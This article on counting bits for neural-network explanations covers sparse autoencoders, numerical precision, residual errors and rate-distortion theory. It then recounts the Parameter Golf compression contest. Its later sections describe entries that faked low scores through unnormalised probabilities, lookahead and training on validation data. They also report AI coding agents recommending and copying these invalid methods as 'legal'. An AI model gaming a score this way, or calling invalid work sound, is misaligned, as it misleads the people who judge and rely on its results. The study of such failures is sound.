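The estimate of λ and the number of values needed both rise during training, so they would be correlated even if neither determined the other. The formula also predicts a linear relationship between λ and the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of values, but the fits use the number of values itself. The estimates of λ are only in the hundreds, so for the model with 6.9 billion weights the formula would allow far less than a millionth of a bit per weight, which can't be right. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are unrealistic for large networks and depend on the settings of the sampling procedure. The experiments support the idea that flatter solutions need less precision, but a checker can't yet use λ to calculate how many bits to count for a network.

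### The same sparse autoencoder at different precisions

The comparison between the GPT-2 SAE and the raw activations used 7 bits per number. Ayonrinde and colleagues call this figure, B, the effective precision. We can keep the 65 active entries and the dictionary of 25,000, change only B, and recalculate:

| B | SAE, bits per token | Raw activations, bits per token | Advantage of the SAE | Tokens needed to pay for the dictionary |
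| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1,210 | 3,072 | 2.5 times | 165,000 |
| 7 | 1,405 | 5,376 | 3.8 times | 77,000 |
| 16 | 1,990 | 12,288 | 6.2 times | 30,000 |
| 32 | 3,030 | 24,576 | 8.1 times | 14,000 |

The SAE's advantage more than doubles as precision rises from 4 bits to 16, though its reconstruction is no better. Each extra bit of precision adds 65 bits to the SAE's description and 768 to the raw activations. The 950 bits that identify the active entries don't change. An explainer can therefore make the SAE look better by choosing a high precision, even though this makes the SAE's own description longer.

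Most of the extra digits in the raw activations record detail that the SAE loses. A fairer comparison would round the raw activations until they also lost 7% of their variance. If they were independent and normally distributed with equal variances, which real activations are not, each would then need about 2.2 bits, or roughly 1,700 bits per token in total. That is about 1.2 times the SAE's 1,405 bits. Another fair comparison would add the bits needed to encode the SAE's residual to its count.

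The last column of the table includes the dictionary, which takes 307 million bits at 16 bits per number, however much text the explainer describes. The number of bits per token therefore depends on the size of the dataset, which is also a free choice. With B = 7 and a dataset of 10,000 tokens, the SAE and its dictionary take about 32,100 bits per token, six times as many as the raw activations. With a million tokens they take about 1,710 bits per token, and with a billion the dictionary adds almost nothing.

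Using 16 bits per number is also a choice. An average dictionary entry is active on 65 out of every 25,000 tokens, so in a dataset of 77,000 tokens it is active about 200 times. Each of its numbers would then need about 4 bits under Rissanen's rule, taken as a rough guide. In a dataset of a billion tokens, the entry would be active 2.6 million times, and each number would need about 11 bits. At 4 bits per number, the dictionary would save as many bits as it takes to store after about 19,000 tokens instead of 77,000.

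### When two machines compute different digits

Even after the two parties agree on a precision, their computers may calculate different numbers. Floating-point arithmetic keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after every operation, so the order of operations can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 equals 100 if you add from left to right, because rounding removes each 0.4. If you add the two small numbers first, you get 101. Graphics processors split long sums into parts, and the order in which they add the parts can depend on the chip and the software.

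These differences are usually harmless, but they can make arithmetic decoding fail. Adler and Tang used Llama 3.1 on a MacBook Pro to compress 100 Wikipedia articles and 50 short excerpts from Jane Austen's *Emma*. None of the files decoded correctly on another MacBook Pro with a different chip.

Their remedy, PMATIC, makes both machines round their probabilities to a coarse grid. Rounding alone isn't enough, because 0.499 and 0.501 can still fall on opposite sides of a boundary. So before each bit of text, the encoder sends a helper bit that says whether its probability is close to a boundary. If it is, both machines use the boundary itself, and otherwise they use the middle of the interval. This guarantees correct decoding as long as the machines' probabilities differ by no more than a set amount. The compressed size of an extract from Wikipedia depends heavily on that amount:

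| Difference tolerated | Compressed size, share of original |
| --- | --- |
| None (ordinary arithmetic coding) | 7.8% |
| 0.00001 | 8.5% |
| 0.001 | 13.5% |
| 0.01 | 24.9% |

The two laptops needed the last setting, since every file failed at 0.001. A description that decodes on both machines is therefore more than three times as long as one that decodes only on the machine that made it. Much of the increase comes from predictions that were nearly certain. Each token consists of 17 binary digits, and at the last setting PMATIC never uses a probability above 0.875, so each digit takes at least 0.19 bits, however certain the prediction.

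Integers solve the problem with less computation. A fixed-point program stores 0.1 as 6,554 in units of 1/65,536, and sums of whole numbers come out the same in any order, provided they don't get too big for the machine. *Effortless Cross-Platform Video Codec* (2023) credits Ballé and colleagues with identifying the problem in neural image compression and proposing networks that use only integer arithmetic. *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* (2026) explains that only the calculations that determine the probabilities have to match for decoding, so the rest of the network doesn't have to change. *Device Interoperability for Learned Image Compression with Weights and Activations Quantization* (2022) reports that He and colleagues converted just those calculations to 8-bit integers, and their files grew by only 0.35% at the same image quality.

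Integer arithmetic doesn't help if the hardware doesn't actually use it. In *MLVC*, Pärnamaa, Lumiste and colleagues (2026) encoded a video on an Apple chip's neural processor and decoded it on an Intel one, and the picture was completely corrupted even with an integer version of the codec. Some of these processors emulate 8-bit integers with floating-point numbers, and others round or combine operations differently. Pärnamaa and colleagues solved the problem by including the numbers that determine the probabilities in the message, shared across groups to save space. This makes the message longer, but the decoder no longer has to calculate those numbers.

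A checker can avoid most of this by using integer arithmetic on an ordinary processor, where it is exact. Ribeiro and colleagues report that the compressor G9-V1 also replaces the sigmoid, which turns its scores into probabilities, with a stored table, so that two machines cannot round it differently.

The same drift also affects the activations an explainer describes. Two machines running the same network on the same text can produce activations that differ in their last digits, so a lossless description of one set won't match the other exactly. The checker has to either compare the decoder's output with a stored copy of the activations or accept an error at least as large as the difference between the machines.

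## How much does the treatment of errors change the count?

The GPT-2 SAE uses 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for the raw activations, but this comparison doesn't account for the 7% of the variance that the SAE loses. A checker can correct for this by comparing descriptions with equal error or by also counting the bits needed to encode the residual.

### Trading bits for error

Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded, describes how many bits an approximate description needs. The rate is the number of bits, and the distortion is the average error. For a tolerance D, the rate-distortion function is the smallest rate at which any code can keep the average error within D:

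R(D) = min I(X; X̂), over all reconstructions X̂ with average error at most D.

The mutual information I(X; X̂) is the number of bits that knowing the reconstruction X̂ saves in an exact description of X. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) explains that the sender deliberately discards the rest of the information needed to describe X exactly in order to meet the tolerance.

For squared error and a number drawn from a bell curve (a Gaussian) with variance σ², the formula becomes

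R(D) = ½ log2(σ²/D),

so each extra bit cuts the squared error to a quarter. If GPT-2's 768 activations were independent Gaussians with equal variances, the best possible code would need this many bits:

| Variance explained | Bits per number | Bits per token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.50 | 384 |
| 80% | 1.16 | 892 |
| 90% | 1.66 | 1,276 |
| 93% | 1.92 | 1,473 |
| 99% | 3.32 | 2,551 |
| 99.9% | 4.98 | 3,827 |

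Loosening the tolerance from 1% to 10% halves the count, although nobody has learned anything more about the network.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, compare descriptions at equal error. They use the vision model DINOv3 to test whether an SAE should group its dictionary entries into blocks that switch on together. For each activation vector, they count the bits needed to name the active blocks, give the values inside them, and encode any part of the residual that exceeds the tolerance, plus a share of the bits for the dictionary. An SAE that reconstructs badly therefore saves little by using fewer bits for blocks and values, because its residual takes more. At a tolerance of 20%, one of their designs gave its shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four entries. Blocks also generally did better at tolerances of 1%, 5% and 10%, though the best size varied,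 and the researchers are more confident that blocks help than they are in any particular size.

The count for the residual also depends on which formula is used. In theory, a component of the residual with variance λ takes ½ log2(λ/δ) bits if λ is above the tolerance δ, and none otherwise. Fel and colleagues use ½ log2(1 + λ/δ) instead, because it changes more smoothly. The two formulas differ by half a bit when λ equals δ, so over 768 components the totals could differ by up to 384 bits.

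*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) also applies rate-distortion theory to SAEs, but uses the number of active entries as the rate and leaves out the dictionary. This rate is fine for studying the trade-off, but it isn't a bit count.

### Paying for the residual

Suppose the checker wants the GPT-2 activations exactly, at the same 7 bits per number as before. Assume that the activations and residuals are both Gaussian, that every dimension has the same variance, and that the SAE leaves 7% of that variance unexplained in each dimension. The residuals are smaller than the activations, so they need fewer bits at the same precision. The saving is ½ log2(1/0.07), or 1.92 bits, per dimension, which comes to 1,473 bits per token across the 768 dimensions.

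| Part of the description | Bits per token |
| --- | --- |
| SAE message | 1,405 |
| Residual (5,376 − 1,473) | 3,903 |
| SAE message and residual | 5,308 |
| Raw activations | 5,376 |

The exact description is 68 bits shorter than the raw activations, a saving of 1.3%. Without the residual, the saving appeared to be 74%, so nearly all of that apparent compression came from the tolerance.

At equal error, the best code for independent Gaussians needs 1,473 bits to explain 93% of the variance, again 68 more than the SAE. The earlier estimate of roughly 1,700 bits assumed that each number was rounded separately, which takes a quarter of a bit more per number. If the activations were independent Gaussians with equal variances, no code could use fewer than 1,473 bits at this error, so under this accounting the SAE captures a little structure that the raw code doesn't use.

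Small changes would erase the 68-bit saving. If the SAE explained 92% of the variance instead of 93%, the exact description would be 6 bits longer than the raw activations. If the explainer sent each active value at 16 bits instead of 7, the description would be 517 bits longer than them. High precision no longer makes the SAE look better once the residual is counted, because extra digits lengthen the raw activations and the residual equally. At 68 bits saved per token, it takes about 4.5 million tokens to offset the dictionary's 307 million bits, compared with 77,000 without the residual.

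### When one direction holds most of the variance

The assumption of equal variances is badly wrong for many language models. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) report that the first principal component, the direction in which activations vary most, accounts for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the models they studied. In GPT-2 it accounts for 96.85%. The share is so large because a few tokens produce enormous values.

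An explainer could therefore account for more than 93% of the variance in that layer by sending one number per token. For Gaussians with these variances, the rate-distortion limit at a 7% tolerance falls from 1,473 bits per token to about 2.3. A checker who accepted any description within that tolerance would have to accept one that leaves out the other 767 directions entirely.

Unequal variances change the cost of an exact description too. Delisle and Tan trained their own GPT-2 SAEs, with 3,072 dictionary entries and 64 active at a time. At 7 bits per value, such a message takes about 1,189 bits. Their SAEs leave only 0.44% of the total variance unexplained, but 14.1% of the variance outside the main direction. We can estimate the saving on the residual both ways:

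| Assumption | Saving on the residual | Exact description compared with raw activations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal variance in all 768 dimensions | 3,003 bits | 1,813 bits shorter |
| One dominant direction, the other 767 equal | about 1,094 bits | about 95 bits longer |

The second row is still a rough estimate, because the other 767 variances aren't equal either. An SAE that reconstructs many low-variance directions well could save more, and one that ignores them would save less. For a reliable figure, the checker needs the variance of the activations and of the residual in every direction, which can't be calculated from a single percentage.

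The public GPT-2 SAE comes from a different layer, and Delisle and Tan trained on different text, so their figures aren't direct corrections to the 68 bits. But they show that assuming equal variances can change the count by far more than 68 bits.

### What shape do the errors have?

The residual calculation also used a Gaussian distribution for the errors. Reconstruction errors often have a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, with many close to zero and a few large. A standard model for such errors is the Laplace distribution, which falls off exponentially on both sides of zero.

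Someone who codes Laplace errors with a Gaussian code of the same variance wastes

½ log2(π/e) ≈ 0.104 bits per number,

or about 80 bits over 768 numbers, which is more than the SAE's whole saving. The opposite mistake, coding Gaussian errors with a Laplace code of the same variance, wastes about 62 bits. If we keep the equal-variance assumption, the SAE's exact description then has these lengths:

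| Actual errors | Code assumes | Exact description | Saving over raw activations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian | Gaussian | 5,308 | 68 |
| Gaussian | Laplace | 5,370 | 6 |
| Laplace | Gaussian | 5,308 | 68 |
| Laplace | Laplace | 5,228 | 148 |

The last two rows have the same SAE and the same errors, but the saving more than doubles. An explainer who improves the code for the residual but leaves the raw activations at a flat 7 bits will seem to have found a better explanation.

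A more flexible error model can need more bits. De Andrade, Harell and Bajić (2026), in *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference*, compressed the activations of GPT-2-style networks using three learned models of the activations' distribution. At equal prediction quality, the two more elaborate models needed about 20% and 89% more bits than the simplest. De Andrade and colleagues think this is because the elaborate models are harder to learn from limited data.

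### Which errors should count?

So far, error has meant squared error on the activations. But a small error in one direction can harm the network's predictions more than a large error in another. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) distinguishes the network's problem of preserving the information its task requires from the SAE's problem of preserving the activations themselves.

*SAEBench* (2025) gives the usual score for damage to the predictions, called loss recovered:

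(H* − H0) / (H_orig − H0),

where H_orig is the network's normal loss, H* is its loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations, and H0 is its loss when zeros replace them. The score flatters an SAE if zeros do a lot of damage. Suppose the reconstruction raises the loss from 3.30 to 3.45. If zeros raise it to 10, the SAE recovers 98% of the loss, but if they raise it only to 5, the same SAE recovers 91%.

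Delisle and Tan's measurements show how far variance explained and loss can diverge. For the second row of the table below, they sent the main direction separately as one extra number and trained the SAE on the rest.

| Network and SAE | Variance explained | Variance explained outside the main direction | Rise in loss, bits per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, ordinary SAE | 99.96% | 67.0% | 0.167 |
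| Qwen-2.5-7B, main direction separate | 99.98% | 78.2% | 0.094 |
| Gemma-2-9B, ordinary SAE | 93.3% | 78.3% | 0.116 |

The ordinary Qwen SAE explains far more variance than the Gemma one but harms predictions more. Comparisons between different networks are somewhat imprecise, but the two Qwen rows come from the same network. Between those rows, the increase in loss shrank by 44% while variance explained barely changed.

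Two versions of squared error can rank SAEs in opposite orders. When Delisle and Tan rescaled Qwen's activations to make the directions more equal before training, the error outside the main direction fell by 39%, but the total error became 2.4 times as large.

The errors look very small if we count only how much they worsen predictions. In Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 experiment, the reconstruction raised the loss by 0.116 bits per token, while encoding the residual exactly would take more than 4,000 bits per token. De Andrade and colleagues passed activations between two parts of a network using only 150 bits per token, compared with 12,288 uncompressed, with no loss of prediction quality. They trained the networks with a penalty on bits, which probably made the activations easier to compress, and the 150 bits don't include the compressor. Still, 150 bits is about a ninth of the SAE's message,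 even though the compressed file wouldn't count as an explanation.

A replacement network can also behave differently without changing the loss. Suppose a coin lands heads half the time. A network that gives heads a probability of 80% and a replacement that gives it 20% have the same average loss, but their predictions differ on every flip, with a KL divergence of 1.2 bits.

The average error can be small even when some individual errors are large, so a checker might limit the worst case instead. Rounding each Gaussian activation to a grid that leaves 7% average squared error also keeps every error below 0.46 standard deviations. An SAE with the same average error doesn't guarantee any such limit. The worst case is hard to find for complicated descriptions. Bushnaq and colleagues kept finding more damaging combinations of subcomponents when they searched for longer.

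### Errors on which inputs?

Every average also depends on the inputs, including whether the checker counts the first token of a passage, where activations are often enormous. In Llama-3.1-8B, according to Delisle and Tan, leaving out that token reduces the main direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. A message containing only each token's coordinate along that direction would therefore account for nearly all of the variance with the first token included, but very little without it. In Qwen-2.5-7B the share stays at 99.7%, so leaving out the first token doesn't fix the problem in every model.

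For a set of public SAEs trained on Qwen models, the share of variance unexplained outside the main direction was 92 to 220 times the reported total. Removing the roughly 0.8% of activations with the most extreme sizes made the two figures nearly match.

The count can also depend on passage length. The public GPT-2 SAEs were trained on passages of 128 tokens. On passages of that length, the layer 7 SAE explains about 93% of the variance and raises the loss by about 0.2 bits per token. On longer passages, it explains about 86% and raises the loss by about 1.6 bits per token. Under the equal-variance assumption, an exact description of the longer passages' activations using this SAE would be longer than the raw activations.

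### Is the remaining error just noise?

Requiring an explainer to reproduce every digit seems unreasonable. Someone who explains how a clock works doesn't have to describe the scratches on its case. Networks contain accidental detail too. In the exact GPT-2 description, the residual takes 3,903 of the 5,308 bits, and if most of that is noise, the score mainly measures how well the explainer encodes noise.

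To help decide how much error to tolerate, Fel and colleagues rounded DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely and tested how well simple classifiers and predictors could still use them. Performance at recognising and outlining objects hardly fell until the rounding had destroyed about 20% of the variance. Depth estimation kept 95% of its accuracy only if the loss stayed near 10% or below. A checker who looked only at object recognition would therefore dismiss as noise some of what depth estimation needs. For 768 Gaussian dimensions of equal variance, tightening the tolerance from 20% to 10% adds 384 bits to the count.

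There is also direct evidence that SAE errors aren't just noise. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, used linear functions of the original activations to predict the errors of SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. These functions predicted 15% to 72% of the variance in the errors and 70% to 95% of the variance in their size. Larger SAEs mostly had large errors on the same passages as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues take this to mean that the SAEs are missing whole groups of directions. Even the unpredicted part of the error raised the network's loss roughly in proportion to its size.

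These predictions don't immediately shorten the residual, because they use the original activations, which the decoder doesn't have. But they make it hard to justify leaving the whole 7% out of the count.

An SAE's errors are also spread unevenly over what the network represents. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports tests on artificial data, where the researchers knew the true features. In one test, an SAE explained 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of 3,200 features. In a more realistic test, where some features were much rarer than others, training favoured the most frequent ones.

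Allowing some average error matters if the checker is looking for rare, dangerous behaviour. With a 7% tolerance, a description could lose the activations completely on 70,000 out of every million tokens, provided those tokens had average variance and the rest were exact. Missing dangerous behaviour on one token in a million would fall well within that tolerance. Measuring loss doesn't help much, because if the reconstruction made the prediction of that one token 15 bits worse, the average would rise by only 0.000015 bits. This can happen even if the explainer hides nothing, since training an SAE to minimise average error does little to make it learn something so rare.

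Counting errors in the code length, instead of tolerating them, closes this gap in principle. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) proposes judging an explanation by the logarithm of the probability it gives the data, minus the explanation's complexity. Apart from the sign, this is the length of a two-part code, and every error adds to that length. If an explanation gives a dangerous output a probability of one in a billion, encoding that output takes about 30 bits each time it occurs. If the explanation gives it a probability of zero, no finite message can encode it.

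But an exact description of a million tokens of GPT-2 activations takes about 5.3 billion bits, so an extra 30 bits would go unnoticed. Even in an exact description, the dangerous behaviour may appear only as unexplained digits in the residual. To find out whether an explanation covers the behaviour, the checker has to measure the error separately on inputs that trigger it, which is difficult if nobody knows which inputs do.

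## What happened when thousands of entries competed on a compression score?

From 18 March to 30 April 2026, OpenAI ran Parameter Golf, a public contest in which people trained small language models and competed for the fewest bits per byte on a fixed set of web pages. The score was meant to be a description length, though entrants didn't have to explain a network. More than a thousand people took part, most of them using AI coding agents, and their entries and arguments are public. They made real improvements, but they also found many ways to lower the score without shortening any description.

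According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, the weights and training code together could take up at most 16 MB, and training could take at most ten minutes on eight Nvidia H100 processors. The score came from a validation set of 50,000 documents, which the models weren't supposed to see during training. Participants submitted more than 2,000 entries as pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code repository) on GitHub, where anyone could read and copy them.

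OpenAI's starting model scored 1.2244. *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) reports that the best verified score before the deadline was 1.058, and OpenAI later accepted an entry at about 1.057. Some of the gain came from the scoring procedure. The starting model was scored on separate blocks of 1,024 tokens, so tokens near the start of a block had almost no context. Overlapping the blocks gave each scored token 960 tokens of context and lowered the score by 0.032 without changing the model. Storing weights at 6 bits instead of 8 also helped, because it freed about 4 MB that contestants used for more weights.

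The validation text is about 151 million bytes. At 1.2244 bits per byte it would compress to 23.1 MB, and at 1.057 to 20.0 MB. Neither figure includes the model, because the contest capped its size instead of adding it to the score.

### A score without a decoder

The scoring program had access to the text, so entries did not have to produce a compressed file. For each token, the program added −log2 p to a running total, where p was the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It then divided the total by the number of bytes in the text.

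This is a good shortcut if the probabilities are genuine, since arithmetic coding could then produce a message of almost exactly that length. But the program adds up whatever numbers it gets, so a bug that sets p to 1 for every token produces a score of zero.

A decoder doesn't have the text, so it has to calculate a probability for every possible next token before it knows which one is right. Decoding is also slower than scoring a known text, because a decoder has to recover each token before it can predict the next one, while a program that already has the text can score many positions at once. Entries had ten minutes for evaluation, so the organisers had a practical reason to skip decoding.

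### Probabilities that added up to 1,000

On 27 March, OpenAI's *Pull requests* (2026) listed new entries claiming scores of 0.0881, 0.0274 and 0.0165 bits per byte. The entry claiming 0.0165 had "Compliance-First" in its title. The lowest claim was 0.00000035, in pull request #959 by himanalot. At that rate, the whole validation text would fit into 53 bits, or less than seven bytes.

Most of these entries used an n-gram cache, which counts the tokens that have followed each short sequence so far. If "United" has appeared ten times and was followed by "States" eight times, the cache predicts "States" with a probability of 80%. The idea is sound, and a decoder could keep the same counts as it went along.

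The problem came from how the programs stored the counts. One table counted contexts, another counted each context together with the token that followed it, and the program divided the second count by the first to get a probability. Each table had a fixed number of slots, called buckets, and a hash function assigned each count to a bucket, so unrelated sequences often shared one.

Suppose these collisions add L unrelated counts to every bucket in both tables. A context that has occurred n times then has a count of n + L. Each of the V possible next tokens also gets L extra counts, so their probabilities add up to

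Z = (n + VL) / (n + L).

Z should be 1. The contest's original vocabulary had V = 1,024 tokens, which split the validation text into about 62 million pieces. Spread over 2^20 buckets, that gives L = 59, and Z depends on how often the context has occurred:

| Times the context has occurred (n) | Sum of the probabilities (Z) |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 1,007 |
| 100 | 381 |
| 10,000 | 7 |

For a context that has never occurred, the program gives every possible next token a probability of 59/59, or 100%, including the one that actually comes next. The score therefore improves as the table fills with junk.

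No decoder could work with such numbers because they violate the Kraft inequality. An arithmetic coder would have to fit pieces with a total width of 1,000 into an interval of width 1, and shrinking the pieces to fit would add log2 1,000, or about 10 bits, to every token.

Normalising probabilities means rescaling them so that they add up to 1. In this example, it would leave the cache nearly useless. In a context that has never occurred, each token would get a probability of 1/1,024, the same as guessing uniformly. That takes 10 bits per token, or about 4.1 bits per byte, since the tokens average 2.44 bytes. Even a token that had followed a context 100 times out of 100 would get only 159/60,516, or about 0.3%.

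One contestant knew about the problem and still made the same error. In pull request #972, Idan3011 (2026) looked up the counts for all 1,024 tokens at each position, described the result as normalised, and reported a score of 0.3922. An earlier version had scored 0.2722, and Idan3011 attributed the 0.12 difference to collisions that had artificially lowered the earlier score. But the new code still divided by the context's count instead of by the sum of the 1,024 counts.

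AnirudhRahul (2026) corrected the denominator the same day in pull request #978, *Rerun of #972 with actual full-vocab normalization*, and got a score of 1.5134, compared with 1.1474 for the network alone. Idan3011 agreed that the whole gain had come from collisions and closed the entry.

The corrected score is 0.366 bits per byte worse than the network's, or about 0.9 bits per token. The entry blended the cache and the network equally. An equal blend gives each token at least half the probability the network gives it, so it can't score more than 1 bit per token worse than the network. The cache therefore did nearly as much harm as it could have in an equal blend.

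### Using the answer to predict it

In pull request #880 (2026), RoyiRa claimed a score of 0.1003. An accompanying table marked the entry "Pass" on six rules, including the time limits, the size limit and scoring each token only once, but it had no row for whether the probabilities added up to 1. An OpenAI organiser, valerio-oai, disallowed the entry because its hashed caches didn't normalise correctly and looked ahead to the token they were predicting.

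The organisers also applied this ruling to earlier entries. Maio recalls in *Return to the Competition* losing a score of 0.9642 to it on 27 March, the day an article celebrating the score went online.

Pull request #786 by shinegami-2002 (2026) used a hashed cache to lower a network's score from 1.1218 to 0.8128. A reviewer, MatoTeziTanka, pointed out that the program included the token being predicted when it chose a bucket, and that it found an entry for 99.994% of tokens. These facts may not show that the program looked ahead, because any scoring program has to look up the probability of the token that occurred, and collisions alone could explain much of the hit rate.

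Looking up the right answer becomes cheating when the answer affects how the program predicts. Suppose the network gives tokens A and B 50% each, and the cache contains only A for this context. A program could use the cache whenever it has an entry for the right answer, and the network otherwise. It would give A 100% when A comes next and B 50% when B comes next, so the probabilities add up to 150%. A decoder can't follow this rule, because the rule depends on the token it has yet to decode.

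The participant leon2k2k2k explains a clearer example, from pull request #1420, in a history also called *Parameter Golf*. The program kept hints about how the current word might continue, but it read the next token first and used the hints only if that token did continue the word. A later version, #1514, removed these hints and kept a simpler one based only on past tokens, which the best final models still used.

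Other entries went through the text twice. In pull request #868, aamodbhatt (2026) claimed a score of 0.1181 using a network that scored about 1.16 by itself. The program scored the text once while filling a cache, then rescored the early parts, where the cache had been nearly empty. By then, the cache contained the passages it was predicting, so the organisers closed the entry. To decode the early parts, a decoder would have needed cached counts from later text it hadn't decoded yet.

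### Four conditions, and agents that copied what broke them

The contest had started without complete rules. Participants worked out four conditions during it in a GitHub discussion, Issue #1017, which leon2k2k2k summarises:

1. The probability of a token depends only on the tokens before it.
2. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to exactly 1.
3. The program scores a piece of text before it trains on it.
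4. The program scores each token exactly once.

The third condition allows test-time training, in which a model adjusts its weights during evaluation as it reads the text. A decoder could make the same adjustments, because it would only train on text it had already recovered. In principle, an arithmetic decoder could reproduce the text from any entry that met all four conditions, as long as the tokens preserved the text and the encoding and decoding machines calculated the same probabilities.

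OpenAI enforced the conditions mainly by reading code, but at times it received hundreds of submissions a day and couldn't inspect them all by hand. It used Codex, its coding agent, to build an internal triage bot that monitored new entries and flagged them for human review. OpenAI also reran every entry on the record leaderboard, but this couldn't catch a wrong denominator, because the program would produce the same wrong score again.

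OpenAI says that when invalid entries produced unusually strong scores, other agents sometimes copied the ideas and continued in the same direction. The pull request threads contain examples. On 26 March, a Claude coding session left a note in one participant's repository describing the method of #868 as "likely legal" and ten times better than the best accepted score. It recommended working on n-gram caches instead of improving the network. Two days later, after the organisers had disallowed #880, someone else copied that entry's cache in a commit co-written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the description "proven +0.1 BPB, legal".

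Automated review could also go wrong. On 11 April, MatoTeziTanka posted a review of #978, the corrected rerun of Idan3011's entry. The review, drafted by a program that searched code for known patterns, reported no n-gram cache and recommended accepting the entry as a clean neural model. But the purpose of the pull request, stated in its description, was to show that an n-gram cache had produced a false score. The review did include a warning that the program might have missed unusual scoring methods.

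Agents and AI coding tools helped with corrections too. AnirudhRahul wrote the fix with Cursor, an AI code editor.

### Dividing a token's probability among its bytes

In late April, a group of entries claimed scores between about 0.85 and 1.01 by adding PPM-D, a classical compression method that predicts each byte from the few bytes before it. PPM-D is good at predicting repeated text, such as a long name that recurs in a document. But the networks predicted tokens, which often contain several bytes, so the contestants had to convert token probabilities into byte probabilities before mixing them with PPM-D's.

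They gave each byte of an n-byte token the probability p^(1/n), where p is the token's probability. The product of the n values is p, so without PPM-D the score doesn't change. The person who opened the GitHub discussion *Legality clarification* asked the organisers whether condition 2 applied to tokens or bytes. The poster thought the method would be valid if it applied to bytes, and hoped for a ruling that would "save a lot of agent-cycles".

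The scoring doesn't give a valid probability distribution over bytes either. In pull request #1905, *PPM-D byte-level scoring is not a valid probability distribution*, leon2k2k2k credits the argument to another participant, sharpobject, and gives a small example. Suppose two tokens of two bytes each start with "a" and have a probability of 25% each, and the single-byte token "b" has 50%. Each byte of a two-byte token gets the square root of the token's probability, which is 50% here, so the two tokens together give "a" a probability of 100%. With 50% for "b", the total is 150%. The correct probability of "a" is 50%, the sum of the two tokens' probabilities.

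The even split also creates room for PPM-D to look useful. leon2k2k2k shows this with the token " today", which starts with a space. The network found it hard to guess, at 12.77 bits, but nearly all of those bits belong to the letters t, o and d. The space was easy to predict, and so were the last two letters once "tod" was known. Converted to bits, the figures are:

| Byte | Even split | Correct split | Even split with PPM-D | Correct split with PPM-D |
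| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| space | 2.13 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| t | 2.13 | 2.19 | 2.18 | 2.24 |
| o | 2.13 | 3.45 | 2.18 | 3.37 |
| d | 2.13 | 7.13 | 2.28 | 7.22 |
| a | 2.13 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| y | 2.13 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Total | 12.77 | 12.77 | 7.01 | 13.02 |

PPM-D assigns high probability to the space, the "a" and the "y", so the program relies on it there. This appears to save about 2 bits on each character, even though the network had already predicted them almost perfectly. With the correct split, adding PPM-D makes the prediction slightly worse.

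The same happened over the whole test. The network alone scored 1.083. Adding PPM-D appeared to improve this to 1.032, but with correct byte probabilities the score was 1.121. leon2k2k2k had submitted one of the invalid entries. Here too, a decoder would have failed, because it would have had to divide its interval among bytes whose probabilities summed to more than 1.

Paudel and Sheshappanavar conclude instead that classical n-gram methods improved even competitive models. Among entries that scored below 1.10, they find that those using n-gram backoff, which falls back on shorter contexts when a longer one is unfamiliar, scored 0.080 better on average than the rest. They find a smaller advantage, about 0.03, for PPM byte mixtures.

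But most of the scores they used were self-reported by contestants. They excluded 48 entries below 0.9, which they suspected of training on validation data. Most of the scores from the flawed byte mixtures are above 0.9, so this filter wouldn't have removed them. Their analysis may have counted scoring errors as improvements. The valid n-gram hint kept in the final models suggests that such methods can help a little, but probably by much less than 0.080.

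### Text without capitals

One tokenizer saved bits by converting all text to lower case, which discarded the information carried by capital letters. In pull request #1578, mikeapedia observed that 21.1% of the entries in an 8,192-token vocabulary were duplicates that differed only in capitalization, such as "the" and "The". Lower-casing the text before tokenizing it freed these entries for other pieces of words.

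The model then had to predict only the lower-case text, while the score still divided by the length of the original. No bits described the capitals, so a decoder would have returned "the nasa launched." instead of "The NASA launched." Comparing the output with the original would have shown that the capitals were missing. The organisers ruled the method out.

In pull request #1729, romeerp kept most of the benefit without losing information. The tokenizer, CaseOps, also converts words to lower case, but it inserts special tokens that mark when to capitalise the next word or write it entirely in capitals. The model has to predict these tokens too, so their bits count towards the score, but they are usually easy to predict. CaseOps became the standard choice for the rest of the contest.

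The standard tokenizer wasn't completely lossless either. It applied a Unicode normalisation that merges some characters, for example turning a superscript 2 into an ordinary 2. If the organisers had required an exact copy of the original files, even their own starting model would have failed on some documents. To avoid this, they would have had to require a copy of the normalised text instead.

Overcounting bytes also lowers the score, because the program divides by the byte count. One entry counted some spaces twice, which inflated the count by about 14%. It reported a score of 1.017, but its actual score was probably between 1.16 and 1.18. Dividing by the size of the decoded file would have avoided this mistake.

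### Training on the validation documents

On 30 April, pull request #2014 reached 1.0576, and soon afterwards other entries claimed 1.047 and 1.043. These new scores looked suspicious because contestants were by then competing over differences of about 0.001. The problem behind them was the most serious at the end of the contest, though it did not involve faulty probabilities.

Many contestants had copied the same script for preparing CaseOps data, most of them without knowing that it contained an error. As leon2k2k2k recounts, the validation set was documents 0 to 49,999, but by default the script started the training data at document 10,000. The models had therefore trained on 40,000 of the 50,000 documents meant for testing them. The contestant with the top score, 1.043, had first found and fixed the error eight days earlier, but it came back the same day.

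The organisers disqualified the affected entries, which put #2014 back in first place until #2135 narrowly beat it with 1.0565.

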